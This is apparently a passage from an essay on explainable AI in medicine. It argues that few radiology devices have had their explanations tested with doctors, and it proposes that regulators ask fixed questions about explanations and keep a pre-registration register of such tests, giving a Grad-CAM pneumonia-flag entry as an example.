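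The figures that Fotopoulos and colleagues quote are about testing, not explanations. But if only 8% of the radiology devices had tests involving a person, then at most 8% could have been tested for whether an explanation helped someone, at least in the documents that Sivakumar and colleagues examined. The real share is probably much lower, because a test with a doctor usually measures the device as a whole.

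Counting the devices that offer explanations would also require a definition of "explanation". A manufacturer might count marks like those that Transpara puts on mammograms, although they are part of the classifier's output. In its principles, the FDA asks for a device's logic only when it is available, so if a summary doesn't mention explanations, the device may have none or the manufacturer may not have needed to describe them.

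Regulators could make their lists far more useful by adding a few fixed questions: whether the device explains individual outputs, by what method, whether anyone has tested the explanation for faithfulness, and whether anyone has compared doctors who saw it with doctors who saw the output alone. Even if every answer were "no", the lists would provide better evidence than they do without these questions.

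### A register of tests

The most informative record would list tests instead of papers. Researchers would enter each test before starting it and add the result afterwards, whatever it was. Medicine already does this for many clinical trials. An entry for a heatmap that accompanies pneumonia flags might look like this:

| Entered before the test | Example |
|---|---|
| Use and recipient | Radiologists decide whether to accept a pneumonia flag |
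| Classifier | Name and version |
| Explanation | Grad-CAM heatmap, with all settings |
| Test of faithfulness | Share of planted hospital marks that the heatmap reveals |
| Test of usefulness | Share of wrong flags rejected, with and without the heatmap |
| Pass mark | At least 10 points more wrong flags rejected, and no more right ones |
| Results due | Within a year of the last reading |

A hospital could then look up its own use of a classifier in the register. It might find that researchers had registered 12 tests and reported results for nine, two of them successful. A search of journals might turn up only the two successes and one failure. The register would also show the three tests with no reported results, so the hospital could ask what happened to them.

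Registering the comparison in advance would keep researchers from crediting explanations with a gain that came from the classifier's output. Recording which version of the classifier was tested would show when a result no longer applied because the manufacturer had changed the classifier. Researchers who are only exploring a new method would not need to register anything, since they are not yet claiming it is ready.

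A company could register an easy test, or set a pass mark that any heatmap would meet, though the entry would at least make that choice public. Companies might also refuse to register unless regulators or hospitals made it a condition of approval or purchase.

At first, the register would have no entries for some uses. A court considering a risk score that comes with an explanation could then see that nobody had registered a test with judges or defendants, which it could not learn from the number of papers on explainable AI.
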